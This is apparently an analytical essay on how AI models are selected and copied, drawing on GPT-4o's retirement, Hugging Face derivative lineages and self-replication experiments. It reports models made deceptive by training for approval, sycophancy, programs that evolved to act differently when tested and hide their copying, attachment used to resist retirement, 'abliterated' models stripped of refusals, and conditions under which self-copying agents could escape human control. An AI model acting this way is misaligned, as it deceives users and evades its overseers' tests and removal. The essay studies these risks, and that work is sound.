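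OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had made newer models the default and let only paying customers select GPT-4o. Wu notes that the company could also switch a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user had picked. Users influenced the outcome, but they could choose only from what OpenAI offered.

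The protest gave GPT-4o another six months in ChatGPT. OpenAI says users' feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, so warmth remained available after GPT-4o was withdrawn. But OpenAI had also tried to make GPT-5 less likely than GPT-4o to foster unhealthy emotional reliance. It wanted to keep the warmth without the dependence, much as a breeder might want loyal dogs that don't mind being left alone.

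That may be difficult if the two traits tend to occur together, as brevity and wrong answers did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. The correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82 overall and nearly as strong in the control condition, so selection hadn't created it. If warmth and dependence are similarly correlated, selecting for warmth will also increase dependence unless developers select against it.

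*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, since attachment seems to have delayed the retirement but didn't prevent it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that some users tried to use GPT-4o to train their own versions of it. A successful imitation would have been outside OpenAI's control.

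### Training models to win an audience

The April update changed several things at once, so it can't show what rewarding approval does by itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this more directly by training models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Their method had three steps:

1. The model writes two messages about the same thing, which is a product to sell, a candidate to promote or a news story to post about.
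2. Twenty simulated people, each with a different persona and all played by GPT-4o mini, read both messages, comment on them and pick one.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 examples for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harms. The table gives results for the second version of the method.

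| Task and harm | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
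| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased in both models. Overall, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, where a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, a trained model wrote 80.

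The audience saw only the messages, so it had no direct way to tell true claims from invented ones or to reward models for honesty. A model that described a watch case as soft silicone, when the product description didn't mention silicone, could win customers who would have objected if they had known.

The study's headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the election figures combine one model's gain with the other's harms. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won almost no extra sales, while Llama did better on social media and spread less disinformation. Training for approval usually made these models less truthful, but their gains didn't always come from deception.

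Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over from simulated customers to human ones, though the false claims may not have caused it.

More recent work suggests that rewarding sellers can harm customers in other ways. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Tian in which an AI optimiser wrote strategic advice for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices.

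### Can later selection undo domestication?

In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that even if firms breed docile models, platforms may then select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters. Adversaries may select for offensive capability, and markets may favour quick releases over safe ones. The researchers write that with so many selectors, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

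Manipulative variants of a model could spread more widely than docile ones even if a developer's tests favour the docile ones. Suppose docile variants pass the tests 90 per cent of the time and manipulative ones 60 per cent, but platforms deploy the manipulative variants that pass twice as widely. Multiplying the pass rate by relative deployment gives manipulative variants a score of 1.2 and docile ones 0.9. To reverse this by testing alone, the developer would have to catch more than 55 per cent of manipulative variants instead of 40 per cent.

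Boudry accepts that later selectors may want different things, but denies that this makes selection blind. A platform that favours engaging models is breeding them for engagement, as in his cigarette example. He also thinks that many breeders make AI less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish one, because dog breeders took their dogs in many different directions.

The argument from variety works only if the breeders want different things and keep separate lines. When every buyer rewards the same trait, one line can take over. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token-charging market, descendants of the most successful founding agent made up 93 per cent of the final population on average, compared with 32 per cent when agents were removed at random. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

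The two sides also disagree about the word "selfish". Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. Boudry answers, using the example of fluffy poodles, that what people wanted already explains the result. He and Friederich said the same about spaniels' genes.

Boudry is right about poodles, whose owners can see the fluff and want it. But a user who wants a sound opinion may mistake a sycophantic model's agreement for one. Boudry attributes AI bred for engagement or attack to "human bad actors", but OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew a sycophantic update once it recognised the problem. To explain why sycophancy succeeded, we need to know what users mistook it for as well as what they wanted.

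Boudry and Friederich themselves find it useful to treat ideas as selfish when people copy them without much reflection, as with superstitions, fads and addictions. Some chatbot use is closer to these cases than to choosing a poodle. Treating ideas as selfish draws attention to what makes people copy a trait, which may differ from the reason they would give.

### Flawed imposed fitness

None of this makes the fitness implicit, because implicit fitness has no outside criterion to correct. OpenAI's criterion was its weighted set of reward signals. When those signals produced a bad result, the company could withdraw the update and change how it judged the next one.

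A badly chosen criterion is therefore a flawed form of imposed fitness, but it can favour the same traits as implicit fitness would. If a company went further than Altman's promise to watch usage, and kept and copied whichever models were used most, its criterion would be close to a count of copies. Any trait that increased use would succeed, whether through usefulness, flattery or dependence. The company would still control reproduction and could choose a better criterion, but until it did, the results might look much like those of an open ecology.

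Users' dependence on a model can also make a criterion harder to change. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update after three days, when few people could have come to rely on it. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and retiring it from ChatGPT took two attempts, six months apart. Removing a whole model is a bigger change than undoing an update, so time may not be the only reason for the difference. But if people become more attached to a model the longer they use it, developers will find it easiest to remove a bad trait soon after release, when they know least about its effects.

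## Fine-tunes and merges of open models as descendants

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it had never published the model's parameters, also called weights. Developers of open-weight models do publish them, so anyone can download a model, change it and upload the new version for others to change further. These derivative models are the closest thing AI now has to offspring. Much of the copying happens publicly on Hugging Face, so researchers can check how far the comparison with biological descent holds.

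### What each kind of derivative inherits

Developers make new models from old ones in five common ways:

- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model further on new examples, which adjusts its existing parameters. The new model keeps most of what the old one had, including faults that nobody noticed.
- **Adapters.** The developer leaves the parent's parameters alone and trains a small add-on. In the popular LoRA method, a matrix of parameters W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Like a parasite in Tierra, an adapter does nothing without its host.
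- **Compression.** Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter. The copy inherits everything, with small rounding errors.
- **Merging.** The developer combines the parameters of two or more models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. This usually works only if the models have the same design and a common ancestor.
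- **Distillation.** The developer trains a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has written. The student inherits behaviour from the teacher but no parameters.

A model can inherit different traits from different models. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained some of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by its R1 model. The resulting models inherited their parameters from Qwen and their style of reasoning from R1.

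### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to build family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, heads a family of 147 models. It has eighteen children, of which thirteen are compressed versions and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, but the tree spans five generations. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

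To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata here means a short record of facts such as the model's licence, languages and task. They gave every term in a record a weight, which was higher if the term appeared often in that record and lower if it appeared in many others. This turned each record into a list of numbers, v. The similarity of two models is then

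similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The similarity score equals 1 if the two records contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. The researchers compared only fine-tunes. They left out merges so that each model had a single parent, and adapters and compressed versions because other models are seldom built from them.

Relatives were more alike than models picked at random, as heredity requires. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. If a tag has two possible values and 15 per cent of children switch it at random, a child matches its parent 85 per cent of the time, while two siblings match about 75 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent switch, a child matches its parent only 40 per cent of the time and a sibling 52 per cent. Siblings match each other more often than they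 match their parent on such a tag only if more than half of them change in the same direction.

Metadata only describes a model, though, so two models with identical records can behave quite differently. Siblings may have similar records partly because the same software filled in their tags. We know from how developers make fine-tunes that they inherit parameters, but the study doesn't measure how much of a parent's behaviour they keep.

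### Traits that drift in one direction

Laufer and colleagues also looked at which traits change between parent and child. Most changes went overwhelmingly one way:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child | How common or consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to looser ones, or to "copyleft" terms that derivatives must keep | 15% of children have a new licence; 84% of changes fit one ordering |
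| Language | From many languages to a few, usually including English | Strong drift towards English |
| Documentation | From long descriptions to short or automatic ones | A parent's is about twice as long as its child's |
| Task | From basic processing, through translation and text generation, to classification | 23% of children have a new task; 95% of changes fit one ordering |

Some of the licence changes may break the parent model's terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet developers of Gemma's descendants most often switch to licences without that condition. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

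In the Price equation, differences between parent and child belong to the Δz term, not the selection term. Licences could therefore become looser at this rate even if every model had the same number of children. The study describes drifts like these as responses to environmental pressure, which makes them sound like natural selection. It shows that many developers alter models in similar ways, but not that the altered models reproduce more.

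### Which models have the most descendants

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most descendants. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in March 2026. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the total at 151,448 by August, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

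The total depends on what counts as a descendant. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a much stricter count, which excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and versions merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By that count, the share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The share of Meta, which makes the Llama models, fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent.

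A dataset called *hf derivatives monthly* breaks an earlier total down by type. The table adds together Meta's two entries.

| Developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Derivatives per base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 497 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 213 |
| Meta | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 111 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 2,284 |

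Qwen's lead comes from adapters. Google and Meta both have more fine-tunes, the type most likely to have offspring, so Qwen may have a much smaller lead in grandchildren, or none. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has by far the most descendants per base model, but almost all of them are adapters, so this count overstates its contribution to later generations.

Rai suggests that a large model family can reinforce itself, because derivatives attract new users who then build more derivatives. Data from 2026 support this only weakly. Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in each of the first seven months, about 40,000 in all, which increased its total by more than a third. If derivatives multiplied like organisms, each as likely to have offspring as those before it, the daily number should also have risen by more than a third, but it rose by a sixth at most. The number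 of developers who want to adapt a model seems to matter more than the number of existing derivatives.

### Is a count of descendants a fitness?

In the Price equation, any count of copies can serve as fitness, including the count of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives. But the count doesn't show whether that fitness is imposed or implicit. A racehorse's fitness is also the number of its foals, even though its owner chooses which mares it breeds with. On Hugging Face, a person usually decides to make each derivative for a purpose, such as translating legal documents or drawing in a certain style.

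The models that people build on most can also be very different from the ones that people use most. Laufer and colleagues found that the model with the most children was Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev, while the most downloaded was a small one that detects explicit images. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek had 31 per cent of open-model use in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27 per cent. Yet DeepSeek has only about an eighteenth as many derivatives as Qwen, probably because its best-known models are too large for most people to fine-tune.

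Downloads are a third measure, but a poor substitute for the other two. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, and that thirteen of those 25 dated from 2022. One small model, which converts sentences into numbers, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software accounts for many downloads. A company may also download a model once, save it on its own computers, and run it for millions of customers.

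Merging creates a different problem, since a merged model has several parents and someone must decide how to divide the credit among them. Having more than one parent need not prevent evolution, because animals that reproduce sexually have two, but a merged model can have any number of parents in any proportions. Merges are still rare. Laufer and colleagues think that if they became common, nearly all the models on the site might become part of a single family. It would then make more sense to follow a particular trait than to compare the success of lineages. Distillation is even harder to trace, because only the people who trained the student model may know which model was its teacher.

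### Many breeders or an ecology?

Müller and colleagues think that many selectors amount to an ecology, while Boudry replies that they amount to many breeders with varied aims. This disagreement applies most directly to open models. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control over copying, whereas anyone can cheaply copy and modify an open model. They add that the conditions for AI to go feral "are not hypothetical in decentralized settings".

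The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of control. Müller and colleagues are right that the original developer loses control over copying. There are 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen itself published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire. As Hugging Face observes, individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now determine much of what typical users can run. But these people are selectors too, just as wheat was a domestic crop even though no single farmer controlled the world's supply.

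Boudry's argument from variety has less support in the data. Developers who never coordinated still changed their models in the same directions. They also start from very few base models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tunes became more concentrated among five developers' models during 2025, even as many more companies released open models. A large share of fine-tuners start from a fresh copy of Qwen instead of continuing separate lines of descent. However, the changes they converged on were harmless. There is obvious demand for English and looser licences, and neither makes a model selfish.

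The dispute depends on whether any trait spreads across lineages even though few selectors want it. The best-known trait that worries safety researchers, not refusing requests, does not meet this condition because people want it. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included two Qwen derivatives labelled "uncensored", each with more than 1.7 million downloads. It also included a version of a DeepSeek model labelled "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered its parameters to stop it refusing requests. The trait has appeared in separate lineages, but the makers of these models added it deliberately and advertise it in the names. Its spread is therefore a case of breeding, even though it undoes some of the original developer's domestication.

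Some reasons for wanting fewer refusals are good. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, leading closed models refused to help analyse the attack code, so the company used a compressed open model.

Thin documentation comes closer to being evidence of implicit fitness. Few users prefer a poorly described model, yet descriptions get shorter from parent to child. The developers who make the copies save effort by writing less, while later users have to work with less information. But this is again a change that happens during copying, and nobody has shown that badly documented models leave more descendants.

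A hidden fault in a popular base model could also spread widely without anyone wanting it. If Qwen had such a fault, most new derivatives might inherit it. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits close to a useful one. The fault would likewise spread because of Qwen's good qualities, and only through Qwen's lineage. Boudry could fairly compare it to the hip problems of some pedigree dogs.

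A strong case for ecology would require a trait that increases copying by itself. Suppose some models tend to recommend their own family when a developer asks which model to build on. Researchers could compare siblings that score equally well on the tasks developers care about but differ in this habit, and count each one's fine-tunes. If 20 of 100 such siblings had the habit and left three descendants each, while the others left two, the habit's share would rise from 20 to 27 per cent in one generation and to about 65 per cent in five. If the habit spread this way in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma lineages, and developers said they would have avoided it had they known, their preferences could not explain its spread.

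Family trees like those of Laufer and colleagues could supply the counts of descendants, but researchers would also have to test the models' behaviour. Until someone does, open models are better described as having many breeders, because the traits known to be spreading suit the people who copy the models. That could change if software made more of the choices. Coding agents now fetch models and data directly from Hugging Face. It isn't clear from the traffic whether a person told them what to fetch, but an agent that picked the base model itself would be a new kind of selector.

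### Withdrawing a model after release

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can still delete the download page, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, stop supporting the model and put stricter terms on the next one. But it can't delete the copies people have saved, or find out how many there are.

Removing a popular model's few main repositories, the pages from which people download it, would still stop most casual users from getting it. The AI Wire reports that 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. But a determined user could upload a saved copy under another name and leave out the tag that identifies its parent. Müller and colleagues warn, in another passage that Boudry quotes, that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving system favour whatever gets round them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a site removed every model with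 "uncensored" in its name, uncensored models with blander names would remain, though the people uploading them, rather than the models, would be evading the rule.

Rana and Singh want revocable variants that carry digital signatures. Revocation works only if the software that runs the model checks the signature, and someone who has the weights can use software that doesn't. Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to record each system's lineage, including its adapters and merges. These records would be useful even if revocation failed. A developer who discovered a fault in a base model could warn everyone known to have built on it, as a cattle breeder might trace the calves of a bull with a genetic disease.

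Often the most effective way to get rid of an open model is to offer a better one. Meta's share of new derivatives fell by three quarters in eighteen months, though nobody withdrew Llama. Lambert and Brand found that Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives, although Meta had released few models in the previous year. A better model is least likely to win over people who value an old one for its dangerous trait. For example, people who keep a model because it never refuses a request have no reason to replace it with one that does.

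## When copying itself would become the measure of success

The selection of open models still looks like breeding, because people make the derivatives for their own reasons. Copying would become the measure of success only if AI systems made and paid for their own copies, and if people could not easily remove the ones they disliked. Researchers have built artificial populations that partly meet these conditions. In these populations, programs or robots spread their own code while an outside test also rewards them for doing a task, so researchers can see which kind of fitness prevails.

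### Programs that must evolve their own copying

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a mathematics test to the soup of random programs that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had studied. The soup contains 524,288 programs, each 32 bytes long, in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. The programs are spread across 32 grids, and those on each grid are given a polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n³. Every program starts as random bytes, so the researchers supply no code for copying or arithmetic.

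Each round has four steps:

1. About one program in 64 has one byte replaced with a random one.
2. The system pairs programs up, usually with a neighbour but one time in twenty with a program from anywhere in the population. It then tests the first of each pair on three numbers between 0 and 15.
3. If the program gets all three answers right, its chance of interacting with its partner rises from 0.3 to 1, less a small charge for the time it took.
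4. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs, runs the result for up to 512 instructions from the start of the first program, and cuts it in half again. If the first program contains code that copies it into the second half, it replaces its partner.

Passing the test gives a program up to about three times as many chances to copy itself, but it doesn't make the copies, so a program that can't copy itself gains nothing. Avida links reward and copying more closely, because its reward speeds up a copying instruction that the designers built in.

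The first replicators to spread repeated one pair of instructions sixteen times. Each pair copied two bytes, so the program needed all 32 bytes for copying and had no room for arithmetic. As these replicators took over, the number of polynomials solved fell, because they overwrote programs that could do the arithmetic but could not copy themselves. Later they were replaced by a second kind, which used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory. This took as few as four bytes, so the rest of the program could evolve to solve polynomials. Task-solving then recovered and kept rising.

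The outside test had rewarded usefulness heavily from the beginning, but usefulness still declined. Although programs that failed the test had less than half as many chances to interact as those that passed, they outcompeted their rivals because the rivals could not copy themselves. The test influenced the population only when some programs could both pass it and copy themselves.

The test influenced how programs copied themselves. When the researchers removed it, compact replicators still took over because they survive mutation better, but they took longer, even though every program then interacted whenever the system paired it. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction and left only a related instruction that copies one byte at a time, and programs evolved a loop around it. These looping programs consistently replaced the early kind with the test in place,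 but without the test they had not finished doing so after ten million rounds.

The researchers also ran a version in which the system did the copying, by overwriting the second program with the first. They wanted to know whether self-copying affected how populations reached their solutions, but the two versions also differed in how much they solved.

| Polynomials | Runs that solved them when programs copied themselves | Runs that solved them when the system copied programs |
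|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | More than 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

A selector who does the copying gets more of what the test rewards. Programs that did not have to copy themselves could use their whole memory for arithmetic, and their offspring were exact copies. Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this variety did not help them solve more. Today's commercial models are like the programs that were copied by the selector, because developers copy them and they don't need to be able to copy themselves.

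### Programs that behaved differently during the test

The charge for time had an unexpected effect. A program that passed the test interacted with probability

p = 1 − 0.3 × k / 512

where k is the average number of instructions it ran during the test. Running time cost nothing during an interaction. Copying itself during the test was therefore a waste, because the system threw away the second half of the memory afterwards.

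In a minority of runs, programs evolved to tell tests from interactions. During a test, the system put one of sixteen possible numbers, all but one of them nonzero, in a part of the processor that always held zero during interactions. Some programs stopped early only when they found a nonzero number there. Others skipped their copying code when they found one, which saved 32 to 46 instructions. By the formula, this raised their chance of interacting by less than three percentage points.

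These programs still had to give the right answers, so they were not cheating. But in 81 per cent of tests, none of the three numbers is zero, and anyone who watched such a test would have seen no sign that a program of the second kind could copy itself. An evaluation of whether an AI agent can replicate might miss the ability for an equally innocent reason. For example, the agent may have learned not to waste money on servers when nothing depends on them.

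### Robots that spread their own controllers

Robotics researchers have studied the same mixture of imposed and implicit fitness in populations where robots pass control programs to one another and no central authority chooses the parents. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017) explain in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* that selection then comes partly from the task the designer sets and partly from the environment, because it determines which robots meet. Robots may get better at the task, but they may also just evolve to meet as many others as possible.

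In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) tested whether a designer can add a task without making robots worse at spreading their genomes. They ran their system, MONEE, with 100 simulated robots. Each robot's genome is a list of 54 numbers that determines how a small neural network steers it. The robot drives around for about 2,000 time steps and then becomes an "egg", which sits still for 200 steps and collects genomes from robots that pass nearby. The egg picks one of these genomes, alters it slightly and starts a new life with it.

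In an earlier system, mEDEA, robots picked a genome at random from those they had received. Fitness in mEDEA is implicit because a genome succeeds by reaching many robots, so evolution favours genomes that make their robot travel. MONEE adds an imposed criterion by giving robots credits for driving over coloured pucks, and the eggs favour genomes with more credits.

Over 64 runs, the robots in MONEE learned to collect far more pucks than robots whose eggs chose genomes at random. They spread their genomes just as well, with eggs in both systems eventually receiving about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps. But the researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case, because a robot that travels a lot both meets more eggs and finds more pucks.

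In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) made the two conflict by having each puck cut a robot's remaining life by a fixed percentage, which left it less time to reach eggs. Robots evolved to avoid the pucks when credits made no difference at the eggs, but when credits did count, they kept collecting at almost the same rate while alive, even if each puck took 20 per cent of their remaining life. The rate dropped noticeably only at 50 per cent, where three pucks leave a robot an eighth of the life it had. Even then, the population collected far more pucks than one with no task and harmless pucks.

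To explain this, Haasdijk measured how strongly each behaviour correlated with a robot's number of offspring. In the runs without a task, collecting pucks correlated more strongly than travelling did, although the difference was small at the highest level of poison. He concluded that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two pressures, and that a small difference can be enough to decide it.

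This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep directing a population that spreads by itself. The robots gave up much of their lifetimes for a criterion that people had imposed. However, every genome had to pass through an egg, and the researchers wrote the rule that eggs used to select genomes. In Cicala and colleagues' soup, by contrast, programs that failed the test could still copy themselves, and at first they took over.

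MONEE could also preserve variety. Its pucks came in two colours, and an exchange rate made credits for the scarcer colour worth more. In one experiment, robots moved faster if they stuck to one colour. Most populations collected almost only red or almost only green pucks until the exchange rate was added, when they collected both in roughly equal amounts. The exchange rate failed when the advantage of specialising became very large. Variety here depended on a deliberate rule that rewarded whatever was rare, whereas Boudry expects many breeders to produce it without coordinating.

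### A growth model with three terms

A simple model, invented for illustration, puts these pressures together for AI systems that people copy and that can also copy themselves. The growth rate of a variant is

r = h·u + s − d

Here u is how useful people find the variant, and h is the number of copies they make per period for each unit of usefulness. Each existing copy also makes and pays for s copies itself. Copies disappear at rate d, because people delete them or because the copies run out of money.

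For a model that only people copy, s is zero. In Tierra, where people copied nothing after the first program, h is zero. In most of the interesting cases, both are above zero.

Suppose a trait makes a variant less useful by Δu but lets it make Δs more copies of itself. It may also change the rate of removal by Δd. The variant with the trait grows faster than the one without it if

Δs − Δd > h·Δu

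For example, suppose people make 0.5 fewer copies per period because the variant is less useful, while it makes 0.8 more copies itself. The trait spreads unless removals rise by 0.3 or more. By the replicator equation, the size of the advantage also determines how fast the trait spreads:

| Extra removals (Δd) | Net advantage | What happens to a trait that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | Reaches half the population in about 15 periods |
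| 0.2 | +0.1 | Reaches half in about 46 periods |
| 0.3 | 0 | Stays at 1% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | Dies out |

Only extra removals of variants with the trait count towards Δd. If a cloud company closes a tenth of all accounts that run agents, regardless of whether those agents have the trait, Δd stays at zero and the trait spreads as before. People can select against a trait by deleting agents only if they can recognise it, so improving detection may achieve more than increasing deletion.

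In the model, a trait that makes a system less useful can also spread without any self-copying (s = 0), if it reduces removals by more than it reduces copying. Hendrycks's system that is hard to switch off is an example. If people make 0.1 fewer copies of it but removals fall by 0.2, it gains share. Self-copying adds a second way for such traits to spread, one that continues after people stop making copies.

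Adding the terms is a simplification. In Cicala and colleagues' soup, they behaved more as if they were multiplied. Solving a polynomial only gave a program more chances to use whatever ability it had to copy itself, so useful programs could vanish. A useful AI model doesn't need that ability as long as people copy it for its usefulness, so a similar collapse is unlikely unless people stop.

Usefulness can also affect s. If an agent sells its work, good work pays for more copies. Each customer decides only whether to pay for a job, and the agent turns the money into copies, so the customers aren't breeders. A bee similarly affects which flowers reproduce, though it is only after nectar. Money from fraud would pay for just as many copies as money from honest work, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. In robot populations, energy often plays the role that money plays here. *Population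 Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026) describes energy as a common proxy for fitness, since robots have to divide it between staying alive and reproducing.

### When a population no longer needs people

A trait can gain share in a population that is dying out, so the condition for a trait to spread doesn't show whether the population could survive without people. If people stop making copies, h·u is zero and the population grows only if s is greater than d. Each copy must then make, on average, more than one copy of itself before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

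Suppose an agent has $10 a day left after paying its running costs, and a copy costs $200. It can afford a copy every 20 days. If agents last 15 days on average before someone removes them, each makes an average of 0.75 copies and the population shrinks. If they last 30 days, each makes 1.5 and the population grows. Assuming a steady rate of removal, 100 agents would become about 37 after 60 days in the first case and about 272 in the second.

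Lower copying costs have the same effect as longer lives. If the price of a copy fell to $100, agents that lasted only 15 days would also make 1.5 copies each. A population just below the threshold needs little help from people to stay steady. In the example with 0.75 copies, people would need to make only one extra copy a day for every 60 agents.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar thresholds. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least covers its costs, which include model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and repeated attempts after failures. Its lineage can persist if it starts new instances faster than others take them down. The second threshold means making more than one copy per average lifetime, because the removal rate is one divided by the average lifetime. The first is weaker, since an agent that only breaks even can keep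 running but has nothing left to spend on a copy.

Qu and colleagues treat independence as a series of levels. An agent that covers its own costs can still depend on a single hosting account, which someone can close however much money the agent has. At the next level it can start copies elsewhere, and at the highest it can also revise its own code and strategy as conditions change.

A simulation of file-sharing servers shows what the lower levels might look like. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a program that rents a server, holds its own Bitcoin and decides every twelve hours whether to extend its lease or pay for a copy. When its money is about to run out, it sends what remains to the richest server it has on record. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers.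 With €10,000 at the start and no income, the population grew to 33 servers but ran out of money by day 153. With simulated income, it kept going for 510 days, usually with between 40 and 80 servers, and recorded 268 births and 190 deaths.

The servers also inherited a trait called caution, which set how much money a parent had to keep when it copied itself. The least cautious kept enough for 81 days and the most cautious enough for 114. Each copy's caution differed slightly from its parent's. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious servers to survive better when income stopped, but they did not, and less cautious servers reproduced faster when income was high. Selection therefore favoured low caution, although nobody had scored the servers for it. This is a very limited form of implicit fitness, because it involved one trait that could vary only within a range the designers had set. The code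 also pulled each copy's caution a fifth of the way back towards a middle value, so inheritance worked against selection.

People also still controlled these servers. Every server checked for new code once a minute and installed whatever it found, so the developers could change the entire population with a single update. Dogariu and Pouwelse found this useful for fixing faults, but note that a real deployment would need protection against malicious updates. They are developing a system in which users vote on changes, so people would still have control, but many more of them would share it.

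### Five conditions

The model and the experiments imply that copying itself becomes the measure of success when a population meets five conditions:

1. **Own resources.** The systems obtain the money or computing power that their copies need. Otherwise whoever pays decides how many there are.
2. **Own copying.** They start new copies without waiting for a person, or a program that a person controls, to choose which ones to copy.
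3. **Heritable variation.** Copies differ in ways that affect how fast they multiply or disappear, and they pass these differences on. A population of identical copies can grow but cannot adapt.
4. **Weak deletion.** People remove copies more slowly than the copies multiply, and cannot reliably single out the variants they dislike.
5. **Many generations.** The population lasts long enough for small advantages to add up.

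A population can survive without people's help if it has its own resources, copies itself and is rarely deleted. To evolve, it also needs heritable variation and time. Something could therefore escape human control without evolving, as most computer viruses do. A population can also evolve for many generations under a breeder, as the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

All of these vary by degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, easy copying can compensate for fast deletion, and a large advantage needs fewer generations to take effect.

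### How the conditions compare with an evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh propose that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. Current frameworks cover a model's capabilities, its purpose, and how well people can oversee and secure it. Rana and Singh argue that these checks don't show when a system becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents under selection.

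The assessment covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, memory and tools. It cites Continual Harness, a method in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. Such an agent can acquire lasting new traits even if nobody retrains its underlying model.

Their five properties only partly match the five conditions:

| Condition | Nearest property in the assessment | Safeguard that Rana and Singh propose |
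|---|---|---|
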